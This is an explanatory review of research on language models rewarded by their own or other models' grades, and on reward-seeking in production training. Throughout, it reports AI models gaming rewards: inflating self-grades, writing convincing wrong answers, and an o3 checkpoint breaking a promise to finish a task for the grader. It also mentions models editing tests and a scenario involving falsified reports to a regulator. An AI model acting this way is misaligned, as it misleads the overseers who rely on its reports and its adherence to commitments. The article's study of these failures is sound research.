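A majority vote can only reward an answer for being common. This is of little use for a task like summarising a news story, where two good answers rarely match. Designers can instead ask the model to grade its own answer and use the grade as the reward, which works for almost any task. But the model can then increase its reward without doing better work, by grading more generously or by writing answers that look better than they are.

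### From written principles to self-rewarding models

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticised and revised its own answers according to a written list of principles. The model also used the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices served as feedback in later training. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, note that the method's developers saw a form of overoptimisation, in which too much training led to stock phrases and overly harsh replies.

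The self-rewarding models of Yuan and colleagues (2024) depended more directly on their own scores. Each model scored several of its answers to a prompt and learned to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) warn in *J-Zero* that this can reinforce the model's biases as a judge. If it slightly favours long answers when scoring, for example, it learns to write longer ones, and no outside evidence corrects the preference.

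### When the grade becomes the reward

Africa and Ting tested what changes when a model's grade starts to determine its reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions.

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside score |
| Honest | Yes | Outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, add single-digit numbers, and summarise news stories in one sentence. The outside score for a summary was its overlap in wording with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

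When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

The honest condition uses the same grading prompt as the selfgrade condition, so comparing the two isolates the effect of tying reward to the grade. This is especially useful for summaries, because a decent summary may share few words with the reference, and a model could reasonably grade it much higher than the outside score. That mismatch is present in both conditions, so it can't by itself explain why grades exceeded accuracy by 0.92 in one and 0.55 in the other.

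The extra 0.37 probably comes from both higher grades and lower accuracy. If accuracy in the honest condition was about 0.20, as in the control, the grades there averaged about 0.75. Linking them to the reward would then have raised the grades by about 0.20 and lowered accuracy by about 0.15. The dominance lemma predicts higher grades but not worse summaries. The summaries may have got worse because each update applied to the answer and the grade together, so a high grade for a bad summary also made that summary more likely.

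Mistral kept an accuracy of about 0.75 on arithmetic even as it inflated its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable enough model may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. In this condition, however, a right answer could increase the reward only by leading to a higher grade.

Suppose Mistral at first graded its correct answers 0.9 and its wrong answers 0.7, and half its answers were correct. The average reward would be 0.8, so training would favour correct answers by 0.1 and discourage wrong ones by the same amount. Once Mistral graded every answer 1, no answer would score above or below the average, and training would stop raising or lowering its accuracy. Mistral could then keep whatever skill it had. Single-digit sums are easy for a model of this size, so it may have had much of that skill before training.

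Inflation was only about 0.20 on film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage inflation because honest work offers a less certain reward. Another, simpler explanation is that a grade cannot exceed 1, so average inflation cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that is right 75 per cent of the time can inflate its grades by at most 0.25, compared with 0.95 for one that is right 5 per cent of the time. Separating the effect of ambiguity from that of low accuracy requires a task with clear answers that the model usually gets wrong.

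### Wrong answers that look right

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, created such a task from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that each have one right answer. Zhou told a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reply in a fixed format without its usual step-by-step reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The model then trained by self-play. For each question, it wrote four answers, judged each one without seeing the right answer, and learned to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected.

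After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of answers on 1,319 test problems, up from 72%. Accuracy went from 21% to 20%, as measured by a hidden check against the correct answers that was not used in training. The figures after training are averages of three runs.

Let a be the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth is

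Gap = (1 − a)f − am

Before training, the judge accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers and 96 per cent of right ones, which gives a gap of about 0.51. After training in one run, it accepted 91 per cent of wrong answers, while the share of right answers it accepted hardly changed. The formula then gives a gap of about 0.72, close to the three-run average of 0.74.

As with self-assigned grades, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a, and it reaches this limit when the judge accepts everything. How close the gap came to the limit is the more informative result.

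| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 4B model, reasoning allowed, on a variant of the problems | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 4B model, factual questions | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The largest gaps therefore come from models that Zhou deliberately handicapped. They still show that severe inflation can occur on a task with clear answers if the model makes enough mistakes.

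In a control experiment, Zhou used the same questions and training method but chose the preferred answers by exact match with the correct answer. The gap changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by about 0.03. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from the training method alone.

The judge was the model being trained, so it might have become more lenient. To check, Zhou had the original, untrained judge mark wrong answers from before and after self-play. On a sample of test problems, it accepted 65 per cent of the earlier answers and 89 per cent of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The later answers were shorter and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

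Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted these answers. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 48 to 57 per cent for a Llama judge, from 76 to 92 per cent for a Gemma judge from Google, and from 57 to 77 per cent for a larger Qwen judge. When the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to agree, they still accepted 55 per cent of wrong answers. When Zhou used this panel's approval as the training reward, its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41 to 73 per cent, with no gain in accuracy.

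Chance affects whether a model finds this strategy. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model as both writer and judge, the pass rate rose significantly in only three of five runs.

The trained Qwen model wrote convincing wrong answers to questions it had never seen, so its new behaviour carried over to similar problems. But this could result from either an aim to win approval or a habit of writing short, tidy solutions. An experimenter could test which by telling the model that its grader distrusts tidy solutions and seeing whether its style changes. Zhou did not run this test, or restore the exact-match reward after self-play to see how long the behaviour lasted.

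### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first tried telling the judge to work out each problem again and reject anything doubtful. It still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before using the one it was marking, it accepted only 1.2 per cent. The answer being marked was visible in both cases, so it had apparently influenced the judge's own calculation in the first.

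A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. It therefore cannot accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong itself, which was about 7 per cent of the time here. Zhou also based the training reward on the judge's independent solution. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy did not improve much.

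This remedy worked well partly because the judge could reason step by step while the model writing the answers could not. This in effect gave the judge the correct answers to nearly all the questions. A model grading its own work at the limit of its ability would not have this advantage.

In Zhou's tests on programming problems, a small model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge picked the one it rated best. When the small model was its own judge, writing a solution of its own before judging widened the gap between approval and true success from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of those solutions were wrong. With a larger judge, the same step narrowed the gap from 0.38 to 0.23.

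### Early success, late collapse

Self-judging can also raise accuracy substantially. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K and let it write out its reasoning. They asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and used its log probability for "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to more than 90, closely tracking that of a model trained on the correct answers. A frozen copy of the original model worked about as well as a judge that changed during training.

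Zhou's model gained no accuracy on the same kind of problem, and the freedom to reason may explain much of the difference. If a model can't reach more right answers by reasoning, it can earn more approval mainly by making its mistakes more convincing. The two studies also used different training methods, so this explanation remains untested.

Rentschler and Roberts then trained for much longer. Accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, as had happened with models trained by majority vote. The solutions became formulaic. They presented the answer as the only logical conclusion, or repeated it many times. Averaging grades from four different models made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

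Rentschler and Roberts found that giving the judge the right answers to a small share of questions made a large difference. They put these answers in the judge's prompt, where the model writing the solution could not see them. Accuracy remained stable when the judge had answers to 10 per cent of the questions, and declined only slightly when it had answers to 1 per cent.

Using the logarithm of the judge's "Yes" probability as the reward may help explain why so few questions with the right answer included were enough. Suppose that on an ordinary question a right answer gets a probability of 0.9, and a wrong answer full of confident phrases gets 0.99. The wrong answer's reward is then about 0.095 higher. Suppose that when the judge can see the right answer, a right answer gets almost 1 and the wrong one only 0.0001. The wrong answer's reward is then about 9.2 lower. If 1 per cent of questions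 include the right answer, the average loss is 0.092, which nearly cancels the gain. At 10 per cent, the loss is about ten times the gain. If the reward were the probability itself, about 8 per cent of questions would have to include the right answer to break even.

### Training the judge as well

Judging ability changed only as a side effect in Rentschler and Roberts' experiment. Designers can also train it deliberately, in the hope that better judging will lead to better writing. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* tried this in October 2026 by training a single adapter to write programs, repair failed ones and choose the better of two. The adapter, a small set of added weights, made up less than 1 per cent of a 3-billion-parameter model.

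By the fifth round, the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the original model's was about 34 times that of a model trained only to write programs. Its average solution had shrunk from 185 tokens to 95. On the separate benchmark, it solved 77.1 per cent of problems, compared with 79.6 per cent for both the original model and the one trained only to write programs, a gap of only about four problems.

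The experiment is weak evidence about self-grading, though. Unit tests supplied the reward for writing programs, so the model could not raise that reward by changing its own verdicts. Judging was also a very small part of the training. Choosing between programs had a weight of 0.05, compared with 1 for repairing them, and the researchers had switched off direct judgments of whether a program was correct. The model with the extra tasks also received more updates. The results are therefore better evidence that different tasks can interfere when they share parameters.

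Chu and colleagues' J-Zero, from August 2026, keeps the judge in a separate network. One language model, the challenger, writes difficult tasks, and another, the solver, learns to answer them. The judge's score is the solver's reward. Between rounds, the judge learns from pairs of answers, but its own scores do not decide which answer in a pair is better.

Half of the pairs treat the solver's answer as better than the challenger's, because only the solver has trained to answer well. In the other half, the solver answers several smaller parts of a task and the challenger combines them. The method treats this combined answer as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt. The judge then minimises

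Loss = −log σ(score of better answer − score of worse answer)

where σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, and training pushes the judge to widen it.

These labels are often wrong at first. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers, and in the opening round its judgements matched 88 per cent of the first kind of label but only 21 per cent of the second, or about 54 per cent overall. Agreement on the second kind later rose to between 70 and 80 per cent, as the solver improved at the smaller parts.

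The solver kept improving for ten rounds. On tasks with checkable answers, its average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4, while a version with a frozen judge reached 52.7. Retraining the judge helped more on open-ended tasks, where the solver scored 20.8, compared with 16.4 with the frozen judge. But other language models graded most of the open-ended tasks, and Zhou's results show that different judges can share the same weaknesses.

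The judge improved slightly on an independent test, from 92.6 to 94.0 per cent. Its largest gain was on pairs where the better answer was written more plainly than the worse one. It ranked 89.9 per cent of these correctly, up from 85.1, so it had become less likely to favour a worse answer for its polish. But the judge began as a specialised reward model already trained on preference data, so J-Zero doesn't show that a language model could improve its own judgement in the same way from scratch.

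### Does calibration prevent inflation?

A judge is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the answers are correct. For example, about 80 per cent of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a calibrated judge of about 27 billion parameters to train Qwen3-1.7B on maths. The judge was a separate, frozen model, so Qwen3-1.7B was not grading its own work.

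They corrected the judge's probability p using

r = σ(a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b)

They fitted a and b on 1,024 answers already marked right or wrong, then kept both values fixed. Accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 72.2 to 76.8 per cent, almost the same as the 76.9 per cent from training on right answers. With random rewards, it rose only to 72.8 per cent.

The reward averaged 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy throughout the 100 training steps, so it showed no sign of inflation. But the reward from a less well calibrated judge, based on the same underlying model, showed none either, averaging 0.09 to 0.13 below true accuracy. The comparison therefore doesn't show that calibration prevented inflation. The judge was also far larger than the model it judged, and that model was already right on most test problems.

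Another reason for doubt is that the formula preserves the order of the probabilities for any positive a. With a = 1 and b = −1, for example, 0.9 and 0.8 become 0.77 and 0.60. If the judge scores a wrong answer above a right one, the wrong answer will still get more reward after this correction. Calibration can make a reward more informative, but it can't by itself remove the errors that a policy might learn to exploit.

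Calibration can also fail when the questions change. On problems that the model mostly got wrong, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17 per cent were. Even so, the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9 to 10 per cent during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work for FuturixAI, the company that built the judge, suggest refitting a and b on about a hundred answers to hard problems.

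### Adding self-ratings to an outside reward

An agent can also use its own ratings without giving up the original reward. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, trained agents to do household tasks, science experiments and online shopping in text simulations. Before each action, the agent wrote a short assessment of its progress and labelled it positive, neutral or negative. The labels were worth 0.1, 0 and −0.1, and the total reward was

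R = task reward + λ × sum of the agent's ratings

The weight λ was 0 for the first 40 steps of training. It rose to 1 by step 50, stayed there until step 70 and returned to 0 by step 80. The last 20 steps used only the task reward.

With λ at 1, the agent had an incentive to rate its actions generously and prolong tasks. Success typically earns a reward of 1, and a household task can last up to 50 actions. An agent that rated every action positively and never finished would earn 5, while one that gave the same ratings and succeeded in ten actions would earn only 2. The schedule limited how long training could reinforce such behaviour.

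The table shows how often the smallest model succeeded at online shopping.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Task reward only, no written assessments | 32.0% |
| Assessments before each action, but no reward for them | 49.2% |
| Ratings rewarded at full weight from the start | 39.7% |
| Ratings phased in but not out | 53.2% |
| Ratings phased in and then out | 56.3% |

Most of the improvement came from writing an assessment before acting. Using the ratings as a reward added about 7 percentage points with the full schedule but hurt performance when it started immediately. Wang and colleagues conclude that the early ratings were too unreliable for this.

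In the final stage, training returned to the original reward alone, which resembles a test of whether a new goal would persist. But the researchers measured task success, not whether the ratings had become inflated, so they did not establish that the model had a new goal to reverse.

### What separates success from failure

These designs differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to attribute their results to any one feature.

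| Study | Source of the reward | Outside information used | Length of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa and Ting | Model's own grade | None | 500 rounds | Inflated grades |
| Zhou | Model's own verdict | None | 2 rounds of self-play | Higher pass rate, same accuracy |
| Rentschler and Roberts | Model's own verdict | None, or right answers on 1–10% of prompts | Far beyond the early gains | Collapse without right answers, little or no decline with them |
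| Chu and colleagues | Separate judge that keeps learning | The judge's earlier training | 10 rounds of 15 solver steps | Steady improvement |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | Separate frozen judge | 1,024 marked answers | 100 steps | Improvement without inflation |
| Wang and colleagues | Task success and self-ratings | Task success throughout | 100 steps | Higher task success |

The evidence is strongest for the link between grade and reward, because Africa and Ting changed that link while keeping the grading prompt the same. Zhou's exact-match control supports the same conclusion. The evidence for external anchors is also fairly strong, since Rentschler and Roberts added correct answers to a method that otherwise collapsed. Nobody has separated the effects of ambiguity and low accuracy as clearly.

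Rentschler and Roberts' model would have looked like a success if they had stopped training at its peak. The successful studies trained for 100 or 150 steps, which may have been too few to reveal a late collapse, though the outside information they used may also have prevented one.

### How a rubric's meaning can shift

Many judges follow a rubric, a written list of criteria such as accuracy and completeness. The judge scores each criterion separately, and the reward is a weighted sum:

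r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Keeping the wording fixed does not keep the reward fixed. Shan and Shao call the resulting change semantic drift and describe three causes.

A criterion may come to measure something different because the model's answers change, even if its wording stays the same. While the model makes many mistakes, a criterion like "factual accuracy" separates true answers from false ones. Once most answers are true, it may mainly separate answers by small differences in precision. Shan and Shao cite as evidence a system whose criteria developed from a general demand for mathematical accuracy into a check for one specific number. The wording of those criteria also changed, so the example does not clearly show the same words gaining a new meaning.

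The model may also learn to satisfy the wording without doing what its author intended. Rentschler and Roberts trained models on maths questions that came with the right answer, then tested them with a random answer instead. Models rewarded for correct answers often argued for whatever answer they were given. A model rewarded for reasoning logically from the question to an answer avoided this and still solved more than 80 per cent of the problems. This is evidence that a learned shortcut carried over to a new situation, but self-grading did not cause it, since a model trained on the true labels took the same shortcut.

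Finally, the judge may change. If it shares weights with the model it grades, training that model to write confidently could also change which answers the judge rates as "well supported". The same answer would then get a different score than before, even though the rubric's wording had not changed.

To detect semantic drift, Shan and Shao propose scoring a fixed set of answers before and during training and calculating

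Drift = 1 − correlation between the old and new scores

Suppose a judge ranks four answers A, B, C, D and later ranks them B, A, C, D. The rank correlation is 0.8, so the drift is 0.2. Shan and Shao have not yet tested how well the measure works in practice.

Measuring drift by correlation would miss some of the failures in this section. If a judge raised every grade by 0.3, the correlation would still be 1 and the measured drift 0, even though the grades were badly inflated. The measure would also miss Zhou's convincing wrong answers if the judge were frozen, because a frozen judge's scores for the old answers would never change. To catch both problems, an auditor would need to collect fresh answers throughout training, have people or a reliable answer key mark them, and compare the average marks as well as the rankings.

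## Evidence from the training of production models

Researchers who study self-grading usually train a small model on one reward, so they can tell fairly well what caused a change. Companies train production models on many rewards and kinds of task at once, and may notice a new habit only after release. Two investigations from 2026 examined such training. In one, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to measure whether OpenAI's reasoning model o3 increasingly acted on its beliefs about its grader. In the other, OpenAI investigated why its chatbots kept mentioning goblins.

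OpenAI supplied the reward in both cases, so neither model learned from a reward of its own. o3 had a belief about what the grader rewards, which resembles the copy of the caregiver's reward in the grid experiment because both predict what a teacher will reward. But the copy also trained the agent after the caregiver left, whereas o3's belief could only influence its actions, and the reward still came from an outside grader.

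### What counts as reward-seeking

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a test, the program that scores answers in training, or a monitor that watches the model after release. The boat in CoastRunners was not reward-seeking in this sense, because it circled its targets without representing a grader. The definition covers a model that does what it believes its grader rewards only as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights.

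Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a grader usually rewards what the developers want. If the grader and the developers both favour honesty, a model that tries to follow the developers' wishes and a model that tries to maximise its score will both be honest. Setting up a conflict between the two in the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that. On tests that set up the conflict in the prompt, two checkpoints (saved copies) from the o3 run took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts, so these tests hardly distinguished them.

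### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed before the test began. They used a language model to write documents about a fictional world, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In one version of this world, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership wants single ones. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on a matching set with the preferences swapped. Each set contained about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about leadership. The documents described only these preferences, never an AI system acting on them, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

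An earlier version of the method, which described only one authority at a time, failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learned only about the grader's preference might follow that preference because it assumed users shared it. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences rules out that explanation.

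The next table shows what different models would do if they had promised not to use a certain tool but needed it to finish a task.

| What guides the model | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's preference | Breaks the promise | Keeps the promise |
| The leadership's preference | Keeps the promise | Breaks the promise |
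| A fixed habit | Same in both copies | Same in both copies |

The measure is the difference between the copies in log-odds. If R₁ is how often the model shows a behaviour when it believes the grader prefers it, and R₂ is how often it does so when it believes the grader prefers the opposite, then

Gap = log(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − log(R₂/(1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. Log-odds make it easier to compare behaviours that start at different rates. A rise from 50 to 67 per cent roughly doubles the odds, as does a rise from 90 to 95 per cent, although the second is much smaller in percentage points.

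### Breaking a promise to finish a task

The researchers studied four checkpoints from an o3 training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They compared the honesty of the earliest and latest checkpoints. In the main test, the model had to write a program but could edit files only after a supervisor gave it administrator rights. To get those rights, it had to promise never to use the editing tool, so it could finish the program only by breaking its promise. Each rate below comes from about 300 attempts.

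| Checkpoint | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The belief about the grader therefore mattered far more at the late checkpoint. There, the model had already broken promises at close to the 87 per cent rate before reading any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do so. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. One possible reason is that it already expected to earn more by finishing. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general, regardless of which authority wanted honesty.

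In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against breaking commitments. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests and mark an unfinished task as a failure, so it made the promise and broke it. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning was.

The documents described situations much like this test, which may have made the belief unusually easy to apply. But in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

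### Coding habits with no right answer

For a broader measurement, the researchers used three choices of coding style that hardly matter: building a list in one compact expression or in a loop, using single or double quotation marks, and handling errors gracefully or stopping at once. They set four authorities against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law served as a control because it has little to do with the model's usual work. To cover three styles, six pairs and two directions, they trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, then observed each copy's style on 14 coding tasks.

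Averaged over the tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whichever authority the grader was paired with. For all three pairs that included the grader, the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first was 1.000 to three decimal places. It was 0.62 for users against leadership, 0.84 for leadership against EU law and 0.98 for users against EU law. The gap between users and EU law probably grew too, but the gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. So the model had not simply become more responsive to every authority it read about.

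The rise was uneven across tasks. It was clear in short programming exercises and in the promise task, where the researchers also recorded coding style. In a task that combined code with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank. Ten tasks, added later, placed a small programming problem inside a conflict over safety, such as whether to disable a monitor. In these, 20 of the 30 comparisons involving the grader had a probability of growth above 0.95.

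### Does the method measure what it should?

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority each time on the short programming exercises. But on the other three tasks in this check, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had also leaned towards the grader, and training had shifted this version towards users on every task. The method may therefore be more reliable for measuring a change in a model than for deciding which authority matters most to it.

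An independent check used two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. For the choice between compact lists and loops, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 percentage points to 15. The documents did not mention test editing, so these models seem to have learned something broader than that particular trick. But the comparison didn't include a model trained similarly on tests it couldn't edit, so it can't separate the effect of cheating from that of reinforcement learning on code.

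The most serious alternative explanation for the o3 result is that later checkpoints were better at recalling the documents. Among the longest fifth of reasoning traces in the ten added tasks, the share that mentioned the fictional preferences rose from about 1 per cent at the early checkpoint to 11 per cent at the late one. When the researchers counted only attempts in which the model correctly recalled a preference, the average gap in favour of the grader still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pair. But this filter left very little data, keeping at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's attempts on any added task.

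An attempt could also pass the filter if the model recalled only one authority's preference. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but not that the leadership liked double ones. It may then have followed the only preference it recalled, without choosing between the two. Part of the rise could therefore come from the model recalling the grader more readily.

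The gap still grew when the researchers compared reasoning of similar length, used plain percentages instead of log-odds, or included garbled answers they had originally left out. They also asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents seemed. The late checkpoint's ratings were slightly lower for all the authorities, so the documents about the grader did not appear to be especially believable to it.

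### One training run and a failed replication

The rise comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the 87 per cent figure doesn't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Each measurement also depends on a copy that was trained further to change a belief, and that training may have altered it in other ways. The researchers trained only one copy for each setting. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates fell within 4 percentage points of each other, but any two of the five training sets shared more than 80 per cent of their documents.

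*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking. However, Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model may only mean that the setup needs more work. For now, the o3 result is evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not that it generally does.

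Some support comes from an Anthropic experiment, cited by Højmark and colleagues, that does not depend on fictional documents. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less training reward.

### A new aim, and why it would be hard to test for persistence

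The o3 experiment is better evidence of an aim than the constant answers of models trained by majority vote. A model with a fixed habit, such as answering 0 or writing loops, would keep it whatever it believed about the grader. The late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour when its belief about the grader changed, in tasks where nobody had rewarded it for following the preferences in the documents. The experiment also bears on the dispute over whether trained agents pursue reward, because o3 began as a pretrained language model and Turner's essay had left that case open. It doesn't settle whether the model valued reward for its own sake.

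The experiment did not test whether the aim would persist, and the usual test would be hard to interpret here. If developers noticed the broken promises and changed the grader to reward honesty, the late checkpoint's behaviour would probably improve as soon as it learned of the change, since it kept its promise in 91 per cent of attempts when it believed the grader rewarded this. But it could still be acting on its beliefs about the grader. To find out, the developers would have to give copies of the retrained model opposite beliefs about the grader, as before, and see whether the gap in their behaviour had shrunk.

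### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52 per cent. The company did not find this especially alarming at the time. The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they appeared mostly in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. This setting produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response with the Nerdy setting as without it.

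The model was instructed to use playful language for this personality, which explains some of the difference. To look for a cause in training, the investigators compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs with these words in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets. This figure doesn't measure how often answers mentioned goblins or how much extra reward those answers earned.

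OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without them. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers that mentioned goblins rose from 2 to 6 per cent, the share of other answers that did so might rise from 0.02 to 0.06 per cent. Even an increase that small could add up to many goblins across all of ChatGPT.

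OpenAI concludes that the habit probably spread from the Nerdy training, and proposes a feedback loop that could have strengthened it. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Some of its answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given text, and this makes the habit stronger. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Frogs appeared too, but most of those mentions were justified.

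| What OpenAI measured | What the measurement leaves open |
|---|---|
| Goblins were concentrated in Nerdy responses | How much came from the instructions and how much from the reward |
| The Nerdy reward was usually higher for outputs with creatures | Whether it favoured the words or other playful features of the same outputs |
| Mentions grew in similar proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions | Whether the Nerdy reward caused both increases |
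| Fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained creature words | How much the data changed the model |

For the habit to grow, the loop must also include some selection that favours it. If developers reused a random sample of a model's answers, the share with goblins would on average stay the same. If each round of selection and training instead doubled the odds of a goblin, a share of 1 per cent would rise to 2.0, 3.9 and 7.5 per cent over three rounds. Random reuse could still pass the habit on to a new model that did not have it, and the earlier model's outputs would then preserve the effect of a reward after the reward had gone.

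GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. Its training had started before the investigators found the cause, so the increase doesn't show that the habit survived without the reward. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, was not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless it was clearly relevant.

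GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. But if Nerdy responses contained two-thirds of the mentions, retiring the personality would remove about that share without any change to the model. For later training, OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data, so even if the next model hardly mentions goblins, it will be unclear which change was responsible.

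### Measuring what makes a trait more common

Investigators could avoid some of this work by measuring the pressures on a habit during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for doing this, Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies how training pressures make a model's trait more or less common. The researchers report that, in their main test, this description held across several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. They hope that such measurements will help developers find and correct the pressures behind misaligned traits.

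Related work borrows its mathematics from genetics. The Price equation divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

Change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + transmission

For a language model, the population is the set of answers it might give. An answer's score for the trait is z, the factor by which training multiplies its probability before rescaling is w, and the average of w is w̄. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if training favours answers that have more of the trait. Suppose 10 per cent of answers mention goblins. These answers have z = 1 and w = 1.2, and the rest have z = 0 and w = 1. Then w̄ is 1.02 and the covariance is 0.018, so the share of answers that mention goblins rises by 0.018/1.02, or about 1.8 percentage points.

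Transmission is the part of the change that occurs because the same answer gets a different trait score after training. It is zero when the trait is use of the word "goblin", because training can't change whether a given text contains that word. But training can change how strongly the same text activates a feature inside the network, so transmission may not be zero when the trait is such a feature.

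*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a model's internal features as the model learned to solve school maths problems. In one experiment, the researchers kept each answer's feature scores fixed so that only selection could change the average score. Over 20 training steps, they tracked one feature that initially correlated with high reward, one that correlated with low reward and one that correlated with neither. The initial correlation indicated which way a feature would change, but not reliably how far or along what path.

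The equation can account for a change without explaining why the trait and the reward went together. A gene can become common because it lies close to a useful one, which biologists call hitchhiking. The word "goblin" may have spread the same way if the Nerdy reward favoured playful answers and playful answers happened to contain it. The covariance would be positive whether the reward favoured the word or the style. To find out which it favoured, OpenAI could replace "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same answers and score them again.

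The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar idea to predict which behaviours will spread. Its formula for how much each batch of training strengthens a behaviour is

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

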